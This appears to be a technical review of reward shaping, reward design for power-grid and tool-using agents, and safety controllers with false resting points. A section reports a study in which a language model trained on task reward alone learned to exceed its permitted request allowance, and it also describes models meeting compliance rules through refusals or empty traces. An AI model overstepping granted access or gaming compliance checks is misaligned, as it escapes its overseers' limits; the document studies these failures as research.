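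A potential acts as an initial guess about the value of each state, which experience gradually corrects. The ideal guess is the return from following the best policy from that state. Ng, Harada and Russell tested an approximation of this return in a square grid. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction, and each step gave a reward of −1. Their potential was the negative of the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves. They report that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

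A bad guess can slow learning down. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that if a learner's Q-values start too low, the time it needs to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because trying an action lowers its Q-value and the learner moves on to untried ones.

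### Same best policy, different training results

The theorem compares finished policies and does not predict which of them a learner will find in a limited time. Müller and Kudenko showed this in a 25 × 25 grid, using the ideal potential. The learner soon found the way to the goal when its Q-values started at zero, but it had not found it after 100,000 training steps when they started at −1 or 1. When values start at −1, a poor action can look better after one attempt than the actions not yet tried, so the learner repeats it. When they start at 1, the learner must try every action, perhaps many times, before it can identify the best one.

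A designer can correct this mismatch by adding a constant to the potential of every state except those that end the episode. The constant does not affect which policies are best, but in Müller and Kudenko's experiments it often determined whether training succeeded. In Mountain-Car, where each step carried a penalty of 1, they used the car's speed as the potential and trained neural networks. The best policies came from a shift that cancelled the penalty by adding 1 to the reward for each ordinary step. Training also succeeded reliably with no shift, but not with any other shift they tried. In Cart-Pole, where each step earned a reward of 1, shaping sped up learning with no shift or with shifts that lowered the step rewards, but shifts that raised them left performance close to zero.

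The guarantee requires zero potential wherever an attempt ends, but this can mislead a learner. In another grid, each step had a reward of −1 and γ was 0.95. The designer lowers the potential of every ordinary state by 20 to cancel the step penalty when Q-values start at zero, but this also adds 20 to the reward for the last step of any attempt. Some runs kept returning to a place where an earlier attempt had timed out and did not find the goal within the training budget. Others converged very quickly. With unlimited training, random exploration would eventually have led the stuck runs to the goal.

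Small movements cause another problem, because discounting can give their rewards the wrong sign. With minus the distance to the port as the potential and γ = 0.99, a vehicle 10 metres from the port that drifts 5 centimetres further away earns a reward of about 0.05. Positive potentials reverse the error, so at a potential of 100 the vehicle loses reward for any increase in potential smaller than about 1.01. These errors cancel over a whole attempt, but a learner adjusts its estimates long before it has completed enough attempts for the cancellation to help.

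### A test on a running robot

A controller that acts many times per second changes the robot's state only slightly at each step, so it is exposed to these errors. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run using a controller that acted 100 times per second. The basic reward was for matching commanded speeds, with penalties for effort, jerky commands and falls. The researchers then added scores for an upright torso, a body height near 0.6 metres and suitable leg positions. The robot earned these scores at every step in the direct version, and the change in them from one step to the next in the potential-based version.

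One experiment compared potential-based shaping, direct shaping and no shaping, with ten trials of each. All three versions learned to run about equally well. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but its results were more consistent. Its variance in final basic reward was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 without shaping.

The clearest benefit of potential-based shaping was that it was far less sensitive than direct shaping when the researchers multiplied the weight of each score by factors from 0.1 to 10. With large direct rewards, the robot favoured the scores over running. The reward for an upright torso was especially harmful, because a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. Direct shaping also kept the body close to the target height, at an average of 0.596 metres, while the potential-based robot averaged 0.639 metres and earned more of the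 basic reward.

However, the researchers did not use the exact form the theorem covers. Discounting the potential made training unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping reward while the learner still discounted future rewards by 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee. Over an attempt that never ends, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) plus a bias equal to 1% of what the robot would earn if it received Φ directly at every step. Even at ten times the original weight, the shaping reward therefore has only a tenth of the bias of a direct reward at the original weight. This probably explains part of the robustness they measured.

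Without shaping, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, probably because this helped it avoid falling early in training. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Bahrpeyma reviews a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this if each shaping reward uses the potential in force when the controller leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next:

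F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here Φₖ is the potential at step k. The terms still cancel because the same potential is used for a state when the controller arrives there and when it leaves.

Many learning algorithms store old steps and reuse them. If a program updates the arrival term of a stored step but not the departure term, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds. If it recalculates both with the current potential, the reward has the correct form again. But the shaped problem then changes with every update, and Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem does not cover how well the learner handles these changes.

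Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, recalculate both terms. They show pairs of camera images to a model that interprets pictures and text, and ask it which image is closer to the goal. They use its answers to train a score for each image, which serves as the potential. Reaching the goal earns 1, so they keep the score below 0.9. They set it to zero at the end of an attempt.

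Using the learned score as a potential led to faster learning than the goal reward alone on all five simulated robot tasks. Adding the score directly to the reward interfered with learning on three of them: pressing a button, turning on a stove burner and flicking a light switch. On the button task, the image comparisons were correct only 59.4% of the time.

To test how much accuracy matters, the researchers replaced the model with known answers and corrupted some of them. On a door-opening task, shaping sped up learning when at least 60% of the answers were correct. With fewer than half correct, the robot tended to do worse at first than with the goal reward alone. Even when every answer was wrong, it still learned to open the door, as expected if errors affect learning speed but don't change the best policy.

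Harutyunyan and colleagues used a changing potential to convert arbitrary rewards into a potential-based form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Behboudian and colleagues showing that this conversion can change the best policy, so the method's guarantee does not hold.

### Exploration bonuses

When rewards are very sparse, designers often add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This bonus depends on everything the agent has seen, so a fixed potential for each state cannot express it. The bonus can also distract the agent. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with a novelty bonus tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

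Forbes and colleagues used this game to test several ways of keeping the bonus without changing the best policy. One method lets the agent collect bonuses throughout an attempt and subtracts them all at the last step. With γ = 0.99 and an attempt of 1,000 steps, the learner discounts that step so heavily that the subtraction must be about 23,000 times the bonuses' discounted total to cancel them. Agents trained this way never scored a point.

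Another method subtracts each bonus after a short delay. It worked best with a delay of one step, but even then its agents scored lower than agents given an uncorrected bonus. A third method steadily reduces the bonus to zero by halfway through training. Its agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

The researchers' own method uses learned estimates of future game reward and future bonuses. It adjusts a bonus only when it would make an action look better or worse than the game reward justifies. In one version, they introduced the correction gradually because the estimates are less accurate early in training. Over 20 runs, agents trained with this version scored significantly higher than agents trained with the uncorrected bonus.

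Some of the rewards this method allows are not potential-based, because the total bonus can depend on the agent's actions. This does not contradict Ng, Harada and Russell's necessity result, because the correction relies on estimates of what each action is worth in the particular task. But the guarantee depends on those estimates and on the learning algorithm converging to a policy that no small change would improve.

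## Rewards for permitted moves in power grids and tool-using agents

The docking vehicle receives part of its step reward for making legal moves. Designers can also enforce the rules by removing illegal actions from the controller's options or by subtracting a penalty whenever it tries one. These methods differ in how they affect the choice between acting and waiting.

Removing illegal actions leaves the reward unchanged. If only docking earns a bonus, docking earns more than hovering, however small the bonus. But removal only works if a program can recognise an illegal action before the controller takes it and the remaining actions are enough to finish the task.

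Docking also scores higher than hovering under penalties, because docking legally incurs none. But penalties can still teach an untrained vehicle to stay still. Suppose it tries a random manoeuvre at each of 200 steps, 30% of the manoeuvres are illegal, and each illegal one incurs a penalty of 0.1. The penalties then average 6 per attempt. If the vehicle docks by luck once in 10,000 attempts, the docking bonus must exceed 60,000 for random manoeuvring to earn more on average than staying still.

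Rewarding legal moves, as in the docking task, makes waiting profitable in itself.

Whichever method the designers use, a controller can satisfy a rule that only forbids things by doing nothing. For example, a vehicle can stay out of a closed lane by never moving. Conditional rules have the same weakness. If a vehicle must close every valve it opens, it can satisfy the rule *vacuously* by opening none. To exclude inaction, the designers must add a requirement, such as docking by step 200, unless waiting leads to failure anyway, as it usually does on a power grid.

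### Keeping a simulated grid running

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage over lines that meet at substations. Each line has a thermal limit, above which it overheats. Operators can control how power spreads across the lines only indirectly. They can switch lines on or off or regroup the connections inside a substation, both of which cost almost nothing, or they can change the output of generators.

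Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE, lets a program make these decisions every five simulated minutes. RTE has used it for most of its "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, which began in 2019. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reviews the competing agents and tests many of their design choices.

By default, an agent may change only one substation and one line per step. It must then wait out a cooldown before changing the same substation or line again, and it cannot use equipment that is under maintenance. Choosing an unavailable action is illegal, but an agent that does nothing obeys all these rules.

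The danger is that power flows can overload lines. A line's *loading* is its flow divided by its thermal limit. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) uses a competition as its test. In that competition, a line disconnects after three consecutive steps with a loading above 1, and the agent cannot reconnect it for at least ten steps. The line's power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too. The episode ends in failure if the grid splits or a generator or consumer loses its connection.

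Most of the rewards in the survey depend on line loading. One popular version, from a team that came second in a 2020 competition, uses the highest loading on the grid, ρ:

- 2 − ρ if ρ is below 0.95
- 2 − 2ρ otherwise

The same team's agent instead receives −10 for an illegal action, −300 for an action that ends in failure, and 500 for completing an episode. Some other teams also penalize illegal actions, but several rely on the simulator's rules and add no separate penalty.

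Designers often remove legal actions too, simply to make learning manageable. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) report that a single substation on a larger grid can have over 65,000 possible configurations. They rank a sample of actions by how long each keeps the grid running and give the agent only the best ones. Removing too many can make the task harder. In the survey's tests on a grid with 14 substations, cutting the list from 133 actions to 9 reduced survival from 87% of time steps to 56%.

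### Different rewards, similar survival

Van der Sar and colleagues compared six reward functions on this small grid. They trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and ran each version five times. They trained a second set of agents against a simulated opponent that disconnects lines. The table gives the average share of time steps that each agent survived in tests without the opponent.

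| Reward used in training | Trained without opponent | Trained with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity on the lines | 87.3% | 57.9% |
| Spare capacity, plus 500 for finishing and −300 for failure | 89.1% | 44.9% |
| 1 for every step survived | 87.8% | 68.7% |
| Highest line loading, with the illegal-action penalty of −10 | 86.1% | 46.1% |
| Low energy losses, with an illegal-action penalty of −0.5 | 84.5% | 57.2% |
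| Few overloads and disconnected lines | 86.5% | 74.2% |

The agents trained without an opponent survived for about the same length of time, though their total rewards were very different, partly because the reward functions use different scales. The two versions that penalized illegal actions did slightly worse than the other four, but they also differed in other ways, so the penalty may not be the reason.

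The researchers conclude that the choice of reward has little effect on final performance. The results for agents trained with an opponent weaken that conclusion, because their survival ranged from 45% to 74%. Some of these agents still seemed to be improving when training stopped, so unfinished learning may explain part of the spread. In tests with the opponent, every agent survived less than 6% of the steps on average and none completed an episode, so these tests could show little difference between the rewards.

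### Why inaction pays so little on a grid

In the docking task, an agent can hover safely for the whole episode. On the 14-substation grid, the reward stops when the grid fails, and the agent must sometimes act to prevent failure. An agent that did nothing survived only 20.9% of the steps and never completed an episode. An episode lasts about 8,000 steps, so with a reward of 1 per step the passive agent earns about 1,700 and a trained agent about 7,000. The baseline PPO agents used about 28 different substation configurations on average.

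The same is true of Cart-Pole, where the task is to keep the pole up. Grid operators also care about costs, but they mainly want to keep the grid running. The rewards in the table measure stability in different ways, but all tend to favour longer survival. The result may not apply to restoring electricity after a blackout, because that task has an end state to reach, and a controller could leave the power off without breaking any rule about permitted switching.

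Designers also let the agent act only when the grid is in danger. In the survey's standard set-up, the program does nothing until a line reaches 95% of its limit, then uses the trained policy. When the researchers lowered this threshold to 80% in both training and testing, survival fell from 87% to 45%. Needless switching can destabilize a grid, so waiting is often correct. Marchesini and colleagues similarly add rules for staying idle and restoring the grid's layout, and report that these rules greatly improved every learning algorithm they tried.

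Some designers go further and reward inaction directly. The agent that won the 2023 competition received a bonus of 4 for each step on which it did nothing, on top of the reward based on the highest line loading. If that loading is 1.2, doing nothing earns 2 − 2.4 + 4 = 3.6, while a change that lowers the loading to 0.8 earns only 1.2. But if the change keeps the grid running for another 100 steps at 0.8 with no further action, the agent earns 5.2 on each step, including the bonus. That totals 520, far more than the 2.4 it gave up by acting.

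*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) uses a similar design. The agent receives a large reward for taking no action, a much smaller one for a minimal action and a penalty for any other action. It also loses reward for each line above a loading threshold, and gains α log(t + 1) for surviving to step t, where α is a constant. One trained policy controls the grid in ordinary conditions, and another takes over when a line's loading passes the threshold.

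Peter and Korkali tested the agent on a 14-substation grid with 25% more load than usual and an opponent that disconnected lines at every step. With one line already failed at the start, the average survival figure was 95.1 with the agent and 70.2 without it. With five initial failures, the figures were 99.1 and 0.9. The reward for inaction evidently did not stop the agent from defending the grid. They say that they tried several rewards and found a fairly conservative policy best for survival, but comparing the agent with no agent cannot show how much the reward for inaction contributed.

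### A score with inaction at zero

Survival time gives the passive agent credit for the 20.9% of steps before the grid fails. The competition score that Lehna and colleagues describe removes this credit. It is −100 for an immediate failure, 0 for matching an agent that does nothing, 80 for completing every scenario, and up to 100 if the agent also minimizes costs. An agent that learned only to do nothing would therefore score 0, however many legal steps it took.

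A designer can score the docking task in the same way by subtracting the 100 that hovering earns. Hovering then scores 0 and docking at step 20 scores B − 90, which is negative if the bonus B is below 90. The subtraction lowers every attempt's return by the same amount, so using the result as a training reward would not change which policy is best. It is useful in evaluation because a score of −30 shows that the vehicle would have earned more by hovering, which might not be obvious from the original return of 70.

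### Language models that follow procedures

A tool-using language model calls programs, such as a search function or a file reader, and uses their results. Its owner may care about the order of the calls as well as the answer. For example, a medical assistant that recommends the right drug without first checking for dangerous interactions has not done its job properly.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) writes such procedures as formulas in temporal logic and checks them against the *trace*, the record of the model's calls. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is the satisfied rules' share of the total weight. One of the paper's example rules is that a citation must eventually follow every search. A model that never searches satisfies this rule vacuously.

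The checker can use the same rules to block calls before they run, but only for safety properties. It has to wait until the end of the run to check liveness properties, such as the rule about citations.

Blocking had mixed effects in tests of seven models. When the checker blocked a call with a warning and let the model continue, compliance rose for five of them. Ending the run after repeated violations prevented further ones but also kept the model from finishing, and three models complied less in this setting than with warnings or no blocking. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 56% of tasks correctly without blocking, 79% with warnings and 33% when repeated violations ended the run.

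Even without blocking, compliance and correctness often did not match. Qwen3-Next-80B had an average compliance score of 0.874 but answered 43% of tasks correctly, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.735 and answered 94% correctly.

Elkoussy and Perez also used compliance as a training reward for a small model, Qwen3-4B. They gave it half the weight in the total:

R = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × correctness + 0.25 × e⁻ᵈ

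Here d is the number of edits needed to turn the model's trace into the correct one, with a wrong argument counting as half an edit. The last term gives almost no reward for inaction. If the correct trace has five calls, an empty trace is five edits away and earns e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, before weighting.

During training, average compliance rose from 0.511 to 0.770, correctness from 0.296 to 0.728 and the trace-similarity term from 0.301 to 0.782. Elkoussy and Perez argue that a model rewarded for compliance alone could have produced empty or near-empty traces, and that the joint improvement rules this out. On the full benchmark, the trained model made 9 calls per task instead of 51, but its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%, so the drop in calls did not come from abandoning tasks.

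The argument about empty traces holds for rules that only forbid calls or that apply only after some other call. It fits this benchmark less well because most of the benchmark's rules require particular calls in a particular order. An empty trace would break those rules and satisfy little beyond the bans on certain tools. Elkoussy and Perez report no run with compliance as the only reward, so it is unknown how far a model trained that way would cut its calls.

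The researchers did observe milder versions of the problem. On one nested-loop task, the untrained model produced very short traces that never carried out the loop, yet its compliance score was 0.956. In a separate experiment, models had to find where a function or class was defined in a codebase, and a rule required every name in the answer to appear in a file the model had read. An answer of "I don't know" satisfies this rule because it contains no names. When the researchers gave stricter instructions that allowed refusals, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that were wrong but satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 9.7%, while the share that were correct and satisfied it rose only from 0 to 3.4%. Most of the larger models' improvement on this rule came from refusals.

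### When task reward teaches rule-breaking

The opposite failure occurs when only the work earns reward. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) presents tasks that a model can complete within the rules, but where some violation earns more than any permitted strategy. In one, the model completes computing jobs using its own resources and an allowance of requests to an outside service. The instructions give the allowance, but the service accepts requests beyond it. These extra requests produce real work, so the task reward measures output correctly but does not account for whether the model had permission.

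Shen trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the task reward alone, and another with 1 subtracted from its reward if its history contained any violation. Each copy then made 48 attempts under a restricted allowance.

| Result under the restricted allowance | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
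| Committed a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Average work done, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

All three models reached the minimum goal in every attempt. Task reward increased the model's output, but largely by teaching it to exceed its allowance. The penalty removed most violations and left output slightly above its starting level. When Shen raised the allowance, the model trained with the penalty used the extra requests in 93.8% of attempts without breaking the new limit, and its average work rose to 0.965. It had learned to stay within the current limit without avoiding the service in general.

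The penalty did not teach the model to do nothing, because the reward for permitted work was unchanged. A model that does nothing avoids the penalty but earns less than one that works within its allowance. The model could also complete the task before training, so it did not have to discover permitted work by luck, unlike the untrained vehicle, which docks once in 10,000 attempts.

The best lawful strategy scores higher than the best violation only if the penalty exceeds the difference between their task rewards. If lawful work can earn at most 0.7 and a violation at most 0.95, any penalty above 0.25 is enough. But the penalty is the same for one violation as for many, so a model that has already broken a rule has no further reason to avoid violations during that attempt.

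A model can learn to commit violations even when they are profitable in only a minority of training tasks. In another experiment, Shen made violations profitable in only a quarter of the tasks. After 128 training updates on task reward alone, the model committed profitable violations in 97.9% of its attempts at the computing task under the restricted allowance.

The penalty was less effective once the model had learned to commit violations. Shen continued training two copies of a model already trained on task reward, one with the penalty and one without it. On the computing task, the copy trained without the penalty committed violations in 44 of 48 attempts, and the copy trained with it still did so in 34.

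## Local stability and controllers that stop short of the goal

A controller can stop short of its goal even when it is designed by hand, without training or rewards. Engineers often combine two formulas, one for progress towards the goal and one for distance from danger. Each formula can be sound on its own, yet the combination can leave the system stuck beside an obstacle.

### One function for progress and one for safety

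Consider a vehicle whose controller sets its velocity directly. Its position is x and its velocity is u. A *control Lyapunov function* V assigns each position a number that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. From every position, some velocity must make V fall at a rate that depends on V itself. In the simplest version, the controller must be able to achieve

dV/dt ≤ −V

If it always does so, V shrinks towards zero and the vehicle approaches the goal.

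A *control barrier function* h is negative at unsafe positions, zero on the boundary and positive at the other safe positions. Here the controller must be able to achieve

dh/dt ≥ −h

Far from an obstacle h is large, so this condition lets it fall quickly. On the obstacle's surface h is zero and may not fall at all, so the vehicle cannot enter. (The general definitions allow other increasing functions of V and h on the right-hand sides.)

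The controller cannot always meet both conditions, because an obstacle may lie between the vehicle and the goal. In a design from 2014, Aaron Ames and colleagues gave safety priority. At every moment the controller solves a *quadratic program*, which means minimizing a quadratic cost under linear constraints:

minimize |u|² + pw²

subject to dV/dt ≤ −V + w and dh/dt ≥ −h

The variable w is the shortfall in progress, and p sets the price of that shortfall. The safety condition has no such allowance.

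Engineers have used this design for adaptive cruise control, walking robots and teams of robots. But it does not guarantee that the system will reach its goal, as Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) point out in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*. They give the example of a spacecraft that avoids every collision but fails to dock because its controller does not regulate orientation precisely.

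### Stuck on the far side of an obstacle

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that the design can create false resting points, where the controller sets the velocity to zero away from the goal. In their example the goal is at the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 has its centre at (0, 3). The two functions are

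V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²)

h = ½(x₁² + (x₂ − 3)²) − ½ × 1.5²

The weights of 6 and 1 make V more sensitive to sideways distance than to vertical distance.

Suppose the vehicle is at (0, 4.5), the top of the obstacle, with the goal directly below on the other side. V is 10.125 there, so the progress condition requires V to fall at a rate of 10.125. Moving down would reduce V, but the vehicle is on the surface, where h may not fall. Moving up would increase V. Moving sideways has no immediate effect on V, because the gradient of V (the direction and rate of steepest increase) is (0, 4.5), which points straight up. Staying still, with a shortfall of 10.125, therefore minimizes the controller's objective. Raising p penalizes the shortfall more heavily, but no permitted velocity would reduce it.

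The gradient of h at this point is (0, 1.5), which also points straight up and is a third as long. For a vehicle of this kind, all false resting points lie on the obstacle's surface, at points where the two gradients have the same direction. The ratio of their lengths, here c = 3, helps determine how the vehicle responds to a small disturbance.

### Comparing the curvatures

A resting point is *stable* if the vehicle stays near it after a small push, and *asymptotically stable* if the vehicle also returns to it. It is *unstable* if some small pushes send the vehicle away. If the vehicle slips sideways along the obstacle, V changes in two ways. The sideways distance from the goal grows, which raises V, but the surface curves downward, which brings the vehicle closer to the goal and lowers V. For a small sideways distance s,

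V ≈ 10.125 + ½(6 − 3)s²

The 6 is the curvature of V in the sideways direction. The 3 is the ratio c times the curvature of h in that direction, which is 1. Since 6 exceeds 3, V rises on both sides and the controller brings the vehicle back to the top. At half a metre to the side, for example, V is 10.49.

With weights of 1 and 1, the ratio is still 3 but the sideways curvature of V is only 1. V falls to 9.87 at half a metre to the side, so the vehicle slides off and continues round the obstacle. The top is still a resting point, but a vehicle stays there only if it arrives exactly at that point and nothing disturbs it.

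In general, the resting point is asymptotically stable if

vᵀ(H_V − cH_h)v > 0

for every nonzero direction v along the surface, where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of V and h. The theorem in the 2020 paper asks for this in all directions, which the example fails, because the vertical difference is 1 − 3 = −2. But the proof needs only directions along the surface, and Reis and Aguiar later stated the test in that form. Motion towards or away from the surface doesn't matter because the safety condition itself damps it out.

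With weights of 6 and 1, V rises along the obstacle's surface from 10.125 at the top to peaks of 12.15 near (1.37, 3.6) and (−1.37, 3.6), then falls. If the vehicle touches the obstacle anywhere in this wide region between the peaks, it slides to the top and stops. The safety condition also bends the vehicle's path before it touches the obstacle. In the simulation by Reis and colleagues, a vehicle that started at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, never reached the goal.

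Without the obstacle, V would lead the vehicle to the goal from anywhere, and h keeps the vehicle out of the obstacle. The vehicle still stops short of the goal, with no margin for error. Reis and Aguiar warn that this can force designers to use very conservative safety margins.

### Changing the Lyapunov function

Reis and colleagues proposed rotating V about the goal while the vehicle moves. The curves of equal V are ellipses, and turning them changes the direction of V's gradient. The controller chooses the rotation speed along with the vehicle's velocity. A third condition keeps the gradients of V and h from lining up near the obstacle, so a resting point cannot form there. In simulation, vehicles reached the goal from all the starting positions they had used before, including those that had led to the trap.

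This method requires a convex obstacle and a V whose level sets are not circles, since rotating a circle about its center leaves it unchanged. Tan and Dimarogonas add that the 2020 paper assumes, but does not prove, that the program with the extra condition always has a solution.

Without rotation, no choice of weights removes every false resting point in the example. Reis and Aguiar prove that when V and h are quadratic and the vehicle moves as it does here, at least one such point always remains on the surface. Designers can instead try to make them all unstable. In the example, any sideways weight below 3 makes the top unstable.

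Their controller uses the designer's original V for most of the route. When the progress and safety conditions both restrict the vehicle near an obstacle, the controller gradually changes V to the most similar quadratic function with no stable false resting point there, then changes it back once the vehicle is clear. In a simulation with three elliptical obstacles, the original V left vehicles stuck at one of them, while the adjusted version brought them to the goal from every tested start.

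Even then the vehicle might circle forever, and Reis and Aguiar do not rule this out. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies both such cycles and paths that move away without limit.

### Changing the price of a shortfall

False resting points can also form far from any obstacle if the system moves without being steered. In one of Tan and Dimarogonas's examples, the vehicle drifts away from the goal at a speed equal to its distance r, and V = ½r². It comes to rest where the controller's push exactly cancels the drift:

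x = pVx, so V = 1/p and r = √(2/p)

With p = 1, the vehicle stops 1.41 metres from the goal, and with p = 100 it stops 0.14 metres away. Increasing p, the penalty on the shortfall, brings the vehicle closer to the goal, but the vehicle never reaches it.

In another example, lowering p removes the false resting points from the interior of the safe set. They lie √(112/(15p)) from the goal, so they move outward as p falls and are outside the safe set when p is below about 0.152. But in the simulation with p = 0.1, the system still stopped at false resting points on the boundary.

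Tan and Dimarogonas prove that a resting point on an obstacle remains for every value of p if the two gradients line up there and the drift does not carry the vehicle away from the obstacle.

They therefore changed the quadratic program so that it calculates a correction to a steering rule that would already make V fall everywhere if there were no obstacles. In the drifting example, a rule that steers the vehicle towards the goal with an input equal to twice its distance from the goal more than cancels the drift. The change removes all false resting points away from the boundary, and any on the boundary where the controls have no immediate effect on h. The trap at the top of the round obstacle can remain, because the controls do have an immediate effect on h there.

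### Where several obstacles meet

*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) extended the analysis to overlapping obstacles and to *safety filters*, which change another controller's proposed action as little as possible to keep the system safe. Filters can create the same kind of trap, because the proposed action may keep pushing the system towards a barrier.

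Where several barriers meet, the curvature test covers only directions that run along all of them at once. If two barriers cross at a point in a plane, there is no such direction, so any resting point there is stable whatever the curvature of V. To remove the trap, the designer would have to change the gradients so that the vehicle no longer comes to rest there.

In three dimensions, two overlapping obstacles meet along a curve, so stability only needs to be checked in the direction of that curve. The researchers simulated a system with the goal at the origin and two ellipsoids centred at (−1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 3). The system came to rest at the top of the curve where the ellipsoids met. Their analysis identifies such traps but includes no general method for removing them.

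### Judging the whole attempt

The quadratic program uses only the current rates of change of V and h, so it cannot plan a detour on which V first rises. In a *reach-avoid problem*, the question is whether the system can reach a target set without first entering a forbidden set, and the answer depends on the whole route.

One way to score an attempt uses two measurements. Let ℓ(x) be the distance to the target, which is zero once the vehicle is inside. Let z(x) be positive in the forbidden set, where it gives the depth of the intrusion, and zero or less elsewhere. At each step, take the larger of the current ℓ and the highest z so far. The score is the lowest number this produces at any step:

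score = min over t of max{ℓ(xₜ), highest z up to step t}

The score is zero or less exactly when the vehicle reaches the target without an earlier violation. The *value* of a state is the lowest score that any policy can achieve from it. The value at the top of the round obstacle is zero or less, because the vehicle can still reach the target by a safe route around the side.

This score does not accumulate over safe steps, so a vehicle that hovers one metre from the port scores 1 whether it stays for ten steps or ten thousand. The score always separates success from failure, but its ranking of failures depends on how the two measurements are scaled. A vehicle that cuts 0.3 metres into the forbidden set and then docks scores 0.3, which is better than the 1 for safe hovering, although both attempts fail. Where success is impossible or the controller has not yet learned how to succeed, this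 scaling can determine which failure the controller chooses.

Exact reach-avoid values are impractical to compute for complex systems. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) adapted reinforcement learning to estimate them, using the lowest and highest values over time instead of a sum of rewards. They added discounting so that each update brings any two estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. They proved that Q-learning then converges under conditions similar to the usual ones. The method may miss some states from which success is possible, but this error can be made as small as desired.

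When neural networks were used for larger problems, safety depended on a separate supervisor rather than on the networks' estimates. The supervisor uses a model of the system to predict what will happen and can overrule the learned controller.

### Minimizing cost when success is uncertain

In practice designers also care about costs such as energy, and chance events may prevent a policy from succeeding every time. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting workers and use as little battery as possible. The policy should succeed with at least a chosen probability q and, subject to that, minimize the expected cost.

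They define the value W of a state under a given policy by

W(x) = max{z(x), min{ℓ(x), γE[W(x′)]}}

Here E[W(x′)] is the average value of the next state. With the scale of the measurements set to 1, ℓ is −1 in the target and positive elsewhere, and z is 1 in the forbidden set and −1 elsewhere. The value is therefore −1 in the target and 1 in the forbidden set. A policy certain to succeed after T steps has value −γᵀ, and one that hovers forever has value 0.

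Pan and colleagues prove that whenever W is negative, the policy's probability of success is at least −W. With γ = 0.99, W is −0.82 for a policy that always docks at step 20 and −0.13 for one that always docks at step 200. Discounting thus favours prompt docking, but it also weakens the guarantee for long tasks. The second policy's guaranteed chance of success is only 13%, although it always succeeds.

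To correct for this, they divide −W by the average of γᵀ over successful attempts, which brings the estimate in this example back to 100%. The corrected figure is no longer a proven lower bound. Training uses this figure to determine where to reduce costs and where to improve the chance of success, so a trained policy is not guaranteed to meet the required probability.

The measurement ℓ can also vary with position outside the target, which gives the learner feedback before its first success. The researchers compared this with a simpler value function that gives 1 for reaching the target, 0 for entering the forbidden set and no other feedback. They used the same correction and amount of training for both. The table shows the share of attempts that reached the target.

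| Simulated task | Feedback only at the target or forbidden set | Additional feedback along the way |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (navigation) | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| FixedWing (aircraft) | 47.1% | 87.6% |
| Safety Hopper (one-legged robot, noisy actions) | 32.2% | 94.3% |
| Safety HalfCheetah (running robot, noisy actions) | 43.9% | 79.9% |

With equal training, the method also reached the target more often than an earlier reach-avoid algorithm designed for environments without randomness. It reached the target in 78.5% of PointGoal attempts, compared with 62.3% for the earlier algorithm, and in 88.7% of FixedWing attempts, compared with 74.0%.

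The researchers also tested methods that learn from a reward for reaching the goal and either limit the accumulated cost or subtract it from the reward. Two of the methods with a limit enforced it very strictly. They became overly cautious because every step added to the cost, and they sometimes almost never completed the task. All the reward-based methods also used reward shaping based on distance to the goal.

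On Safety Hopper, when the required probability of success q was 0, the robot barely moved, so costs were very low but it rarely reached the target. Any setting from 0.1 to 0.7 produced high success rates at moderate extra cost. From 0.8 upwards, costs rose sharply while success improved only slightly. The low nonzero settings worked partly because the training method often pushes the probability of success above the required minimum.

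### Reaching the target and staying there

Pan and colleagues count an attempt as successful when the system first enters the target, provided it has avoided the forbidden set until then. By this definition, a car that passes through a parking space at 10 metres per second has reached it, even if it hits a wall a moment later. This makes no difference in the docking task, where docking ends the attempt, but a drone that must hold its position above a platform also has to stay there.

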